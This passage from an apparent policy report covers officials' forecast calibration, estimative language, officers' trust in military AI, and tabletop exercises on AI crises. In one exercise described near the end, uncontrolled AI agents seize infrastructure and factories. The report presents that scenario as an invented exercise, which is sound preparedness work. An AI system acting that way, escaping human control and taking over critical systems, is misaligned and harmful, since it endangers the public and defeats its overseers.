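Officials usually express uncertainty in words, so Friedman had a randomly chosen group use terms such as "likely" instead of percentages. Using words made little difference. Statements the group called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements it gave a "remote" chance were true 12% of the time.

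Some of the overconfidence may come from the questions. Psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. A survey writer looking for interesting facts may also choose ones that surprise people. Guessing Boko Haram's death toll is also very different from a colonel's usual work. But the officials were at least as overconfident about the future as about the present, and the pattern appeared in all nineteen classes and on virtually every subject. Friedman acknowledges that he measured intuitions, not real decisions.

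### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested whether a short reading could reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier classes. They saw a graph of those classes' results and learned that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not done the reading. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average official who did the reading scored better than roughly 60% of those who did not.

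That is a good result for two minutes of training, and the colleges have since built it into their core courses. But the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. About 91% of the improvement came from their being more cautious, so they had not become much better at telling true statements from false ones. They took the survey only once, straight after the training, so the effect might have worn off by the following week.

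Advice to be less certain helps only people who are overconfident. It would make underconfident analysts' confidence even less accurate, and a study in Canada found that analysts throughout one office were underconfident.

### Forecasts in intelligence reports

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in the internal versions of their reports, and experts from outside their division later judged whether the forecast events had happened. The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, and in 94% of the forecasts they gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't.

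The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes calculated that making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, would shrink the typical gap between the analysts' probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Friedman advised his officials to do nearly the opposite.

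The Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 and the officials' 0.280 are not directly comparable. The analysts wrote their own forecasts about regions they knew, and some were fairly safe, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts that were too vague to express as a number. But counting those as 50% would have raised the analysts' score only to 0.097, which is still very good.

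An older set of US intelligence judgements was badly calibrated at first and well calibrated later. Miller (2021) studied nearly 200 judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct, but the early ones were very inaccurate. According to his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, analysts stated 14 judgements as certain in 1957 and 1958, and only 6 were right. From 1960 to 1966 they stated 31 as certain, and 29 were right. Most of the early errors were false alarms, and analysts wrongly suspected some countries more than once, including Belgium and Canada.

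Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. He considered whether President Kennedy's decision to give the subject priority, the test ban treaty of 1963 or the new spy satellites could explain the improvement. But the improvement came before the first two, and the satellites mostly photographed other countries' nuclear programmes. The forecasts normally covered ten years and the improvement had arrived by 1960, so the analysts cannot simply have waited to see which forecasts failed. The improvement was concentrated in countries the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958, where the Brier score improved from 0.520 to 0.065. Better evidence about those countries was probably a large part of the learning.

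Stastny and Lehner, whose study Friedman summarises, analysed 99 forecasts from US intelligence reports and found overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others and poor calibration overall. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so experienced analysts read them and inferred a percentage for each forecast. For 22 of the 83 forecasts read by at least two analysts, the inferred percentages differed by 50 points or more. The calibration results therefore reflect errors in reading the reports as well as errors in the forecasts.

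Of the 24 events that readers took the reports to rate at around 70%, 8 happened, as did 1 of the 29 at around 30%. Its result was mixed because the apparent forecasts were too high at both levels, which counts as overconfidence at 70% and underconfidence at 30%. This looks a lot like the tendency towards belief that Friedman found.

### Why first impressions and finished reports differ

The officials in Friedman's surveys answered from memory and faced few consequences for being wrong. The Canadian analysts drafted forecasts about their own regions, usually consulted other experts and officials, and then had to defend the forecasts to their managers. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability encouraged caution. Analysts who expect hard questions look for what they may have missed, and have good reason to fear being confidently wrong on an important subject.

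These findings could be consistent if first impressions are too certain, research and drafting remove some of the excess certainty, and review removes more, sometimes too much. Friedman offers a similar explanation, but it is still a guess because the studies covered different people, questions and decades. Asking the same officials the same questions before and after a review would be a better test.

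Review is not enough to prevent overconfidence. A senior board supervised the American estimates of 1957, which were still far too confident. Friedman points out that a group can make its members' errors worse, especially when they already agree. The quality of review also depends on who does it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* reports that since President Trump returned to office, the US government has removed senior intelligence staff and reassigned teams of analysts, without any related change in the law.

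Officials' beliefs about AI can come from a first impression or from an agency's written judgement. A minister might watch a model break into a network and decide on the spot that it changes everything. Friedman argues that senior officials often rely on such first impressions, and that it would be highly unusual for them to work through the structured techniques that ordinary analysts use. A minister therefore has reason to discount her own first impression more heavily than an agency's written judgement, at least if the agency has a good record of accuracy, though few agencies can show one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. Every class that Friedman surveyed told him that such feedback was new to them.

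### Estimative language and Directive 203

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to invade Cuba with a force of exiles. Their staff put its chances at about 30%, but the Chiefs told President Kennedy in a report that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", while Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

Estimative language exists to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. The current US rules for it are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued as Intelligence Community Directive 203. In 2004, Congress required that someone check whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007. Congress acted partly because of the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which, according to the National Intelligence University,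 contained unexplained statements of confidence.

An analyst who states a likelihood has to use one of these terms:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

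The directive distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that it is unlikely" is easy to misread. They must also describe their sources, state the assumptions that matter, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, list signs that would change their minds. They must not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

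The directive requires much more of a judgement about AI than the 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment* gives in its statement that AI "has the potential" to help design weapons. An analyst following the directive might write that a rival is unlikely to have, by the end of 2027, a model that can take over a defended network without human help. She would define "defended" and say, in a separate sentence, that her confidence was low because she had only public test scores and one human source. She would state her assumption that the rival could not steal an American model, and say how the judgement would change if it did. She would also consider whether the rival already had such a model and was hiding it. She might list signs to watch for, such as large purchases of chips or break-ins that moved too fast for a human hacker.

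A minister could argue with a judgement like that, and could later find out whether it was right if the rival's secrets ever came out.

Officials who use standard probability words can still be poorly calibrated. The officials Friedman studied used a similar list, though without percentages, and only 68% of the statements they called "almost certain" were true. The bands are also wide. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, which doesn't help a minister who would act at 70% but not at 60%.

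Analysts may not use the scale much. A former US analyst writes in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited applied the directive's framework. That is one person's recollection, but if it is typical, analysts are writing "likely" without meaning 55–80%, and their readers can't tell. The former analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That objection applies to at most two of the bands, because the other five are at least ten points wide.

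### Does any of this apply to AI?

None of the dozen or so questions Friedman quotes is about AI. He describes the surveys as covering military, economic and political affairs, and the last one took place in 2023, well before the models that worry officials now. People who are overconfident about wars and refugees are probably not well calibrated on AI, which most of them know less about. But this is an inference that his study doesn't test.

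The lean towards false positives is harder to apply, because its direction depends on which claim an official hears. Suppose she is told that a model can take over a defended network, and puts the chance at 60%. If she had been told instead that the defenders would stop it, she might have given that 50%, although the two chances should add up to 100%. She might hear the first claim in a threat briefing and the second from a company selling defensive software, so the same bias can easily lead her to overestimate both a rival's AI and her own side's. It can also make her too quick to believe sceptics who say that AI progress is about to stall.

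If divided evenly, the effect is about five points on each version of a question, which is too small to explain the wide split over loss of control in the IST survey.

Friedman recommends dividing the probability among several possibilities. In 2002, US analysts concentrated on whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and gave too little weight to the correct explanation, that they were for rockets. An official judging a hacking model could similarly ask for four probabilities that add up to 100%: that the model can take over a defended network alone, that it needs a skilled human to do so, that it can succeed only if nobody is watching, and that it cannot do so at all.

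The harm from believing too readily depends on how many of the claims are false. In 2026 an official who believed nearly everything she heard about AI and hacking would have been mostly right, and even the AI Security Institute's staff were surprised by how soon AI compromised its hardest network. The same credulity about fitting AI into warships might have misled her. Friedman's rule of thumb, to treat a hunch that feels like 90% as closer to 60%, is a sensible correction for overconfidence, but it doesn't help predict whether AI will turn out to be more or less capable than people expect.

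### Why calibration on AI is hard to learn

Mandel and Barnes mention weather forecasters and bridge players as experts who are very well calibrated. Both make many similar predictions and soon learn the results. Some parts of AI offer close to the same conditions. An official's staff could make ten forecasts at 90% confidence about the next quarter's test results, then count how many came true three months later. Suppose they treated six or fewer correct forecasts as a sign of overconfidence. If their forecasts were really right only 57% of the time, they would have about a 69% chance of detecting it, while a well-calibrated team would have only a 1% chance of a false alarm. Smaller errors take more forecasts to detect. The staff would need about 70 to notice reliably that their 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time.

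These calculations assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently, but AI forecasts often do not, because one unexpectedly good model can make all ten wrong at once.

Officials get almost no feedback on their judgments about bigger AI questions. An official who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 will get a single result, probably after she has left the job, and people may still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. Claims about integration are nearly as hard to judge, since a project that arrives three years late and does half of what the contractor promised is neither a clear success nor a clear failure. Secrecy hides some outcomes, and a good warning can prevent the event it predicts, which makes the person who gave it look wrong. Even sound lessons may be out of date, because an official who learned that she had overrated the models of 2024 could easily underrate those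 of 2026.

The nuclear analysts of the late 1950s had to wait ten years to learn whether their forecasts were right, but their forecasts improved within about two years. If they improved because of better evidence about particular countries, agencies could try the same approach with AI. They could find out what a rival's models can do now and use that to correct a forecast for 2035 well before then.

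## How far officers and defence leaders trust military AI

An officer can know how accurate an AI system is and still use it badly. Suppose an army tests software that finds enemy vehicles in drone footage. A colonel believes it works because it found 95% of the vehicles in trials. She does not trust it in her own sector, where the enemy uses decoys that the trials left out, but she supports buying it because her analysts cannot keep up with the footage. At three in the morning, with forty alerts on her screen, she relies on it, accepting every alert without looking at the pictures.

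An officer could count as an enthusiast or a sceptic about AI, depending on which attitude a survey measures. Once a system is in service, the most direct damage comes from relying on its advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or less than it warrants (algorithm aversion). As an example of automation bias, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, after Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft and crews followed a routine that favoured the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

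### What senior US officers say

Much of the evidence on senior officers comes from Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College. In October 2023 he ran two survey experiments with students there and at the Naval War College, mostly majors, colonels and their naval equivalents. The armed forces will draw future generals and admirals from these students, so they are closer to senior command than most people who take part in such research.

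Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, described an experiment that randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups each read about AI that made either tactical decisions, on the battlefield, or strategic ones, about the war as a whole, with either a human or a machine overseeing it. The fifth group's scenario didn't specify the type of decision or who oversaw the AI. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

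Compared with the fifth group, officers trusted strategic AI 18.8% less when a machine oversaw it and 10.5% less when a human did. They also supported strategic AI under machine oversight 18.3% less. But they supported tactical AI under machine oversight about 6.5% more than the fifth group supported its version, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox". He suggests that officers feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare they do not trust, because army and navy plans depend on hitting targets faster.

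Officers can distrust an AI system and still support adopting it without contradicting themselves. Trust is a judgement about the system, while a decision to adopt it compares it with the alternative. An officer who expects software to miss one sea mine in five may still want it if her divers miss two in five. She may also want the navy to buy a few copies to find the software's faults. Adopting a distrusted system is dangerous mainly if officers keep quiet about their doubts after the purchase.

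Lushenko also found that officers with more education trusted military AI less. Trust was higher among officers who feared that the United States would fall behind if other countries adopted the technology. A rival's purchase may be a good reason to buy a system, but it is poor evidence that the system works, so these officers' greater trust looks like wishful thinking. Lushenko's other experiment gives some reason to doubt that explanation.

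In that experiment, he looked for the features that would make officers trust a system. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, puts the sample at nearly 100 officers, who each rated nine versions of a new AI technology in a war against a powerful adversary. He varied nine features at random, which let him separate the effect of each. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, gives the results on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust):

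| Change in the scenario | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian casualties rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Control passes from human and machine together to the machine alone | −0.09 |
| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 |
| The AI collects intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| Its contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 |

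Officers' trust did not clearly depend on which other countries had adopted the technology, even when those countries were China or Russia. If fear of a rival made officers trust AI, trust should have been higher in the versions where China or Russia had adopted it. It seems more likely that officers who already trust AI worry more about missing out on it.

On average, the officers in Lushenko's study mildly trusted most versions of the technology, although he emphasises their scepticism. Average trust was 0.59 even for fully autonomous systems, above the scale's midpoint of 0.5. It fell below the midpoint, to 0.47, when civilian casualties were highest. Some officers were far more negative in their written comments, including one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

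The large effect of civilian casualties also suggests that officers may not have been rating reliability alone. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But a weapon that reliably kills a thousand civilians performs as expected, so an officer who marks it "strongly distrust" is probably saying that nobody should use it. An official who hears that officers distrust such a weapon may order more reliability tests, which would not address their objection to the killing.

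The results also may not apply to national leaders. Lushenko presents them as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but his scenario describes the US Army using a new technology against an enemy, not a president asking a model whether to go to war. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level, and invites researchers who disagree to test this with strategic scenarios. But officers in his other experiment responded differently to tactical and strategic AI, which is a reason to doubt his argument.

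Both were convenience samples from the same two colleges in the same month, so they provide less evidence than two independent studies would. The officers were also judging hypothetical systems in 2023 and might answer differently after using 2026 models.

Trust also seems to vary with rank or age. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 students training to be officers at universities across the United States. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

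### What people do with the advice

Ratings of trust do not show whether people will follow a machine's advice when it contradicts their own judgement. To test this, Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia and six other countries in 2022. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

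In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer and the participant could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. The results roughly fit. The estimated chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding.

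The drop in switching among participants who knew the most about AI would interest a defence ministry, because it suggests that education can correct overreliance. It is also the least certain part of the result, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. And because the advice was sometimes right, a person who switched less often may have avoided some errors but kept others.

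Participants with above-average trust in AI switched noticeably more often when they read that the AI had been extensively tested, but the description mattered less to those with less trust. If officials behave the same way, a good test report will mostly persuade people who already trust AI.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or under and had been to university. Neither group consisted of senior leaders. The cadets had yet to command a unit in war, and identifying an aircraft in ten seconds has little in common with deciding whether to buy a system or restrict a model.

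To measure mistakes, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer:

| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

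The adjusted figures account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI on average, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group. The groups may also have differed in effort. In the untimed practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing. Some of the public may not have been trying, and a bored participant has little reason to resist bad advice. The public also answered three years earlier, before chatbots became common.

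Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as a measure of algorithm aversion, and conclude that the two groups were equally averse. But they seem to have included rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, because 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, would give about 524 rounds with advice, and they analysed 516. A cadet who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch, so the 44% is not the rate at which cadets rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers out of confidence in themselves.

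The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Relying on the description didn't help them in the experiment, because the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description. Relying on it is sensible if the description is honest, but outside the experiment the company selling the system may have written it.

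Much like the colonel, the cadets distinguished between supporting AI and believing in its abilities. They were more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses for AI, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is generally more accurate than humans. Among the public, many more people agreed than disagreed. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, American practitioners had similar doubts about AI's reliability but high hopes for its use in cyber defence.

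### Approving a strike

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports evidence from a task much closer to war. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on Israeli military personnel. Their two experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract of their article, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

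Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. They showed no automation bias. When participants received more detail about the information behind a recommendation, the gap between human and AI sources disappeared.

Shereshevsky's survey is good evidence that officers will not inevitably rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system proposes, although legal scholars often assume they will. It does not show that the officers were too cautious. They would be right to prefer human intelligence if it were more accurate, and refusing to bomb a crowded building may be wise even when the target is real. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Survey respondents also don't experience the fatigue of a long campaign.

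Even reluctant officers might approve many more strikes with AI than without it. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds fifty in a day. Officers who rejected nine in ten of the AI's proposals would still approve five a day and pass the human-led process's yearly total in three weeks.

### What defence technology chiefs told IBM

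The largest recent survey of defence leaders on AI comes from IBM, which sells AI, cloud computing and consulting to governments. *Defense and Intelligence in the AI era*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value, begins with a page on how IBM can help. Its foreword describes interviews with 600 senior leaders from defence organisations in NATO and Five Eyes countries. Its methodology section describes a survey of 600 chief information officers and chief technology officers in 34 countries. IBM ran the survey with the research firm Oxford Economics in January 2026.

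These people are senior but are not ministers or field commanders. IBM chose people directly responsible for AI strategy or implementation, so most have a professional stake in AI's success.

Nearly 63% of respondents rated AI as very or extremely important to their organisation's strategy, and IBM expects 86% to do so by 2028. Only 10% called their organisation extremely successful in adopting it, while more than 80% reported moderate or limited success. Nearly 60% thought falling behind adversaries was riskier than moving too fast without adequate safeguards.

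These answers are good evidence that the people in charge of defence AI want more of it and find it hard to introduce. The questions IBM published don't cover whether they trust a particular system, how often they think it is wrong, or whether commanders follow its advice. A chief information officer could call AI extremely important because he is impressed by it, or because his minister has told him to adopt it.

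IBM also asked how effective AI would be against ten kinds of risk over the next three years. It says that nearly 70% expected AI to be very or extremely effective against key operational risks, but that is true only of the highest-rated risks. Across all ten, the share ranged from 40% to 68%. These figures are forecasts by people whose budgets depend on them.

IBM found that the readiness of an organisation's computer systems was the strongest predictor of AI adoption, and it advises governments to modernise those systems. This diagnosis may well be right, since Danzig and many American practitioners also think integration is the hard part. But it deserves particular caution because IBM sells that modernisation. Respondents also rated both their systems' readiness and their AI adoption themselves, so an optimistic respondent would score high on both.

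### More accurate, or only more favourable?

The British defence leaders who wrote to their staff in June 2026 wanted to make them less sceptical of AI by getting them to use it more. Whether this would be good or bad depends on whether the staff are too sceptical now. The evidence on that comes from comparing people with different amounts of experience, because none of these studies followed the same people before and after they started using AI.

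Some evidence suggests that people who know more about AI make better use of its advice. Among participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changed answers that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public did, followed its bad advice less often and were less inclined to think AI more accurate than people. But people who choose to learn about AI differ from others in many ways, so these results do not show that a general with no interest in AI would improve with practice.

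Other results fit the view that experience makes people more favourable to AI. In the nine-country survey, people with more background in AI trusted it more. IBM's respondents, who work on AI for a living, considered it vital even though they reported mostly modest success with it. They may have good reasons for both opinions, but their enthusiasm clearly does not depend on having seen AI succeed.

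In the Israeli study, extra detail made participants as willing to act on the AI's information as on a human's. An average approval rate cannot show whether the detail improved their judgement, by helping them approve good recommendations and reject bad ones, or only made them approve more of both.

Good experience with a system can mislead. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A commander who checks fifty recommendations and finds them all correct will naturally start checking less carefully. But a system that is wrong 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting fifty in a row right, so her experience does not rule out an error rate that high. At fifty targets a day, that rate would mean about three wrong targets daily. Officials who already tend to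 be overconfident are unlikely to allow for this possibility.

An armed force could test whether using an AI system makes officers' beliefs about it more accurate or only more favourable. It could ask officers to estimate the system's error rate, give half of them a good version and half a poor one, and ask again after a week of exercises. If use makes beliefs more accurate, the two groups' estimates should diverge, each moving towards the true rate for its version. If both groups come to think better of the system, use has raised their trust regardless of how well it works. Exercises suit this test because the umpires know which vehicles are decoys, whereas a commander at war may never learn that she hit the wrong vehicle.

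## What officials did in workshops and simulated AI crises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. They have to recommend something, and the others can object. The organisers see which claims participants act on and what they ask for first. Survey respondents, by contrast, can call a danger serious without giving anything up. Interviews, such as the 16 that the Institute for Security and Technology held for its survey, give people more room to explain themselves but don't make them choose.

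### What the scenario settles in advance

The people who write a scenario decide what AI can do in it. In May 2026 the US Army played out a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific with US Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the scenario had an adversary using AI to launch wave after wave of cyberattacks that kept adapting to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked reporters that week whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation, and suggested that the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. His question is sensible if attackers become that fast, but the exercise is not evidence that they will, because the Army built that assumption into the scenario.

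On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had members of two House of Representatives committees defend American transport networks in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent played Beijing. Each side divided a limited stock of tokens among ten targets, such as ports and logistics software, and needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target. Nobody knows what Beijing would have done with the same tokens, so the exercise can't have demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, although CSIS's *Red Kraken* concludes that it did. The legislators' choices are more informative. Without a script, they protected the major transport hubs but left exposed some commercial services that the armed forces depend on.

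Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. They highlight the destabilising effects of AI races and the importance of international cooperation. With 43 games, one odd group is unlikely to explain these conclusions, but the game's design might.

### Two claims about AGI

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are the largest such series on AGI with public reports, at least among those discussed here.

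Each RAND exercise lasts two hours. Ten to 16 participants play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, they discuss what to recommend, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse. In an article for RAND's centre on AGI, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and described the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. The centre has since run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

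*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about rival AGI programmes. In the first turn, participants read US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learned that a leading American AI company had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and that it wanted direct government support.

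Participants recognised that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true. The report that the Chinese government had decided to build something in a year implied that a year was long enough, but the decision didn't show this, and a spy in Beijing may be no better placed to judge it than an engineer in California. The American company's claim was explicit, and assessing it meant judging both whether the company had passed its threshold and whether that threshold was a good definition of AGI. The company also requested public support at the same meeting where it announced its breakthrough, so Goldman's advice to look at an expert's interests applies with some force.

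None of the participants could run the model. They debated what was holding AI companies back. The answer affects whether a 12-month timetable is believable, because a programme short of electricity or data will miss its deadline however much money it has. The debate also led to recommendations, often for capital investment and looser energy regulation, and participants saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

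Participants disagreed about what would follow if China reached AGI first. Some thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage, and they recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants' views of how much time the government had depended on what they meant by AGI, so disagreement over the definition, which irritates many practitioners, affected their advice to the president in the exercise.

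Two participants could both believe the company and still give opposite advice, so a test confirming the company's claim would have settled only part of their argument. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage, which is much harder to determine than a model's score.

It is less clear that these beliefs caused the recommendations. Someone who came to the exercise wanting to be tough on China had a good reason to find the first-mover argument convincing. RAND could test this by telling a random half of the groups that government testers had confirmed the company's claim, and the other half that the testers had found it exaggerated. If both halves made the same recommendations, the claim had little effect on them.

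The script also partly explains the demand for verification. The designers gave participants two unverified claims and a deadline, so at least some were likely to want the claims checked. Ten people shared two hours, an average of 12 minutes each to speak, before subtracting time for the briefings. A real committee would have staff who could question the company's engineers overnight, although a real crisis might not allow that much time.

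### Who sat at the table

RAND's participants are often not officials. Girven lists policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders across the series. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, give a breakdown for four runs of another scenario, which adds up as follows:

| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
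|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 33 |

Only a third of the 50 people had served in government, and most of those were in the fourth run. They included former deputy secretaries, serving political appointees, civil servants and a few military officers. RAND first sought people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then others with national security responsibilities, and also followed recommendations from its own AI experts. This way of recruiting favours people who already take AI seriously, as the Institute for Security and Technology's invitations did.

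RAND staff also shape the findings. Notetakers record what participants ask for and what their discussion implies would be useful, and RAND analysts then pick out the key issues. The series exists to identify capabilities and plans that the government may need, so its reports contain long lists of both. A participant's view that the government should do nothing would be hard to fit into that format.

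### What people asked for first

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a huge cyberattack that has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computers and have begun taking over factories.

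In all four runs, participants wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible policies. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States and China would have to work together to lock down networks quickly.

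A questionnaire would probably have missed this, because an official could sincerely say that she fears Chinese hackers, terrorists and rogue AI. She finds out that these fears conflict only when she has to act on one of them.

Participants then looked for steps that would help regardless of who was responsible for the attack. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which infrastructure that was, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could shut down such systems on a large scale.

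In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Every group also wanted international cooperation, including with China. In two runs, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would smash equipment the government needed to end the crisis. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that every group's plans relied on.

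Smith and colleagues set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026, and nothing like it happened in that period. The exercise was not meant as a forecast, so this does not count against it. But a participant may remember the vivid details, forget that RAND invented them, and raise her estimate of the danger without evidence. RAND could check for this by asking participants for their probabilities before and after the exercise.

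*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Although the scenario specified what AI had done, participants still disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

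The officials ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability. It would also detect natural epidemics, so an official who thinks AI's role is exaggerated could still support it. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of what the officials believe AI can do.

### Three European cabinets

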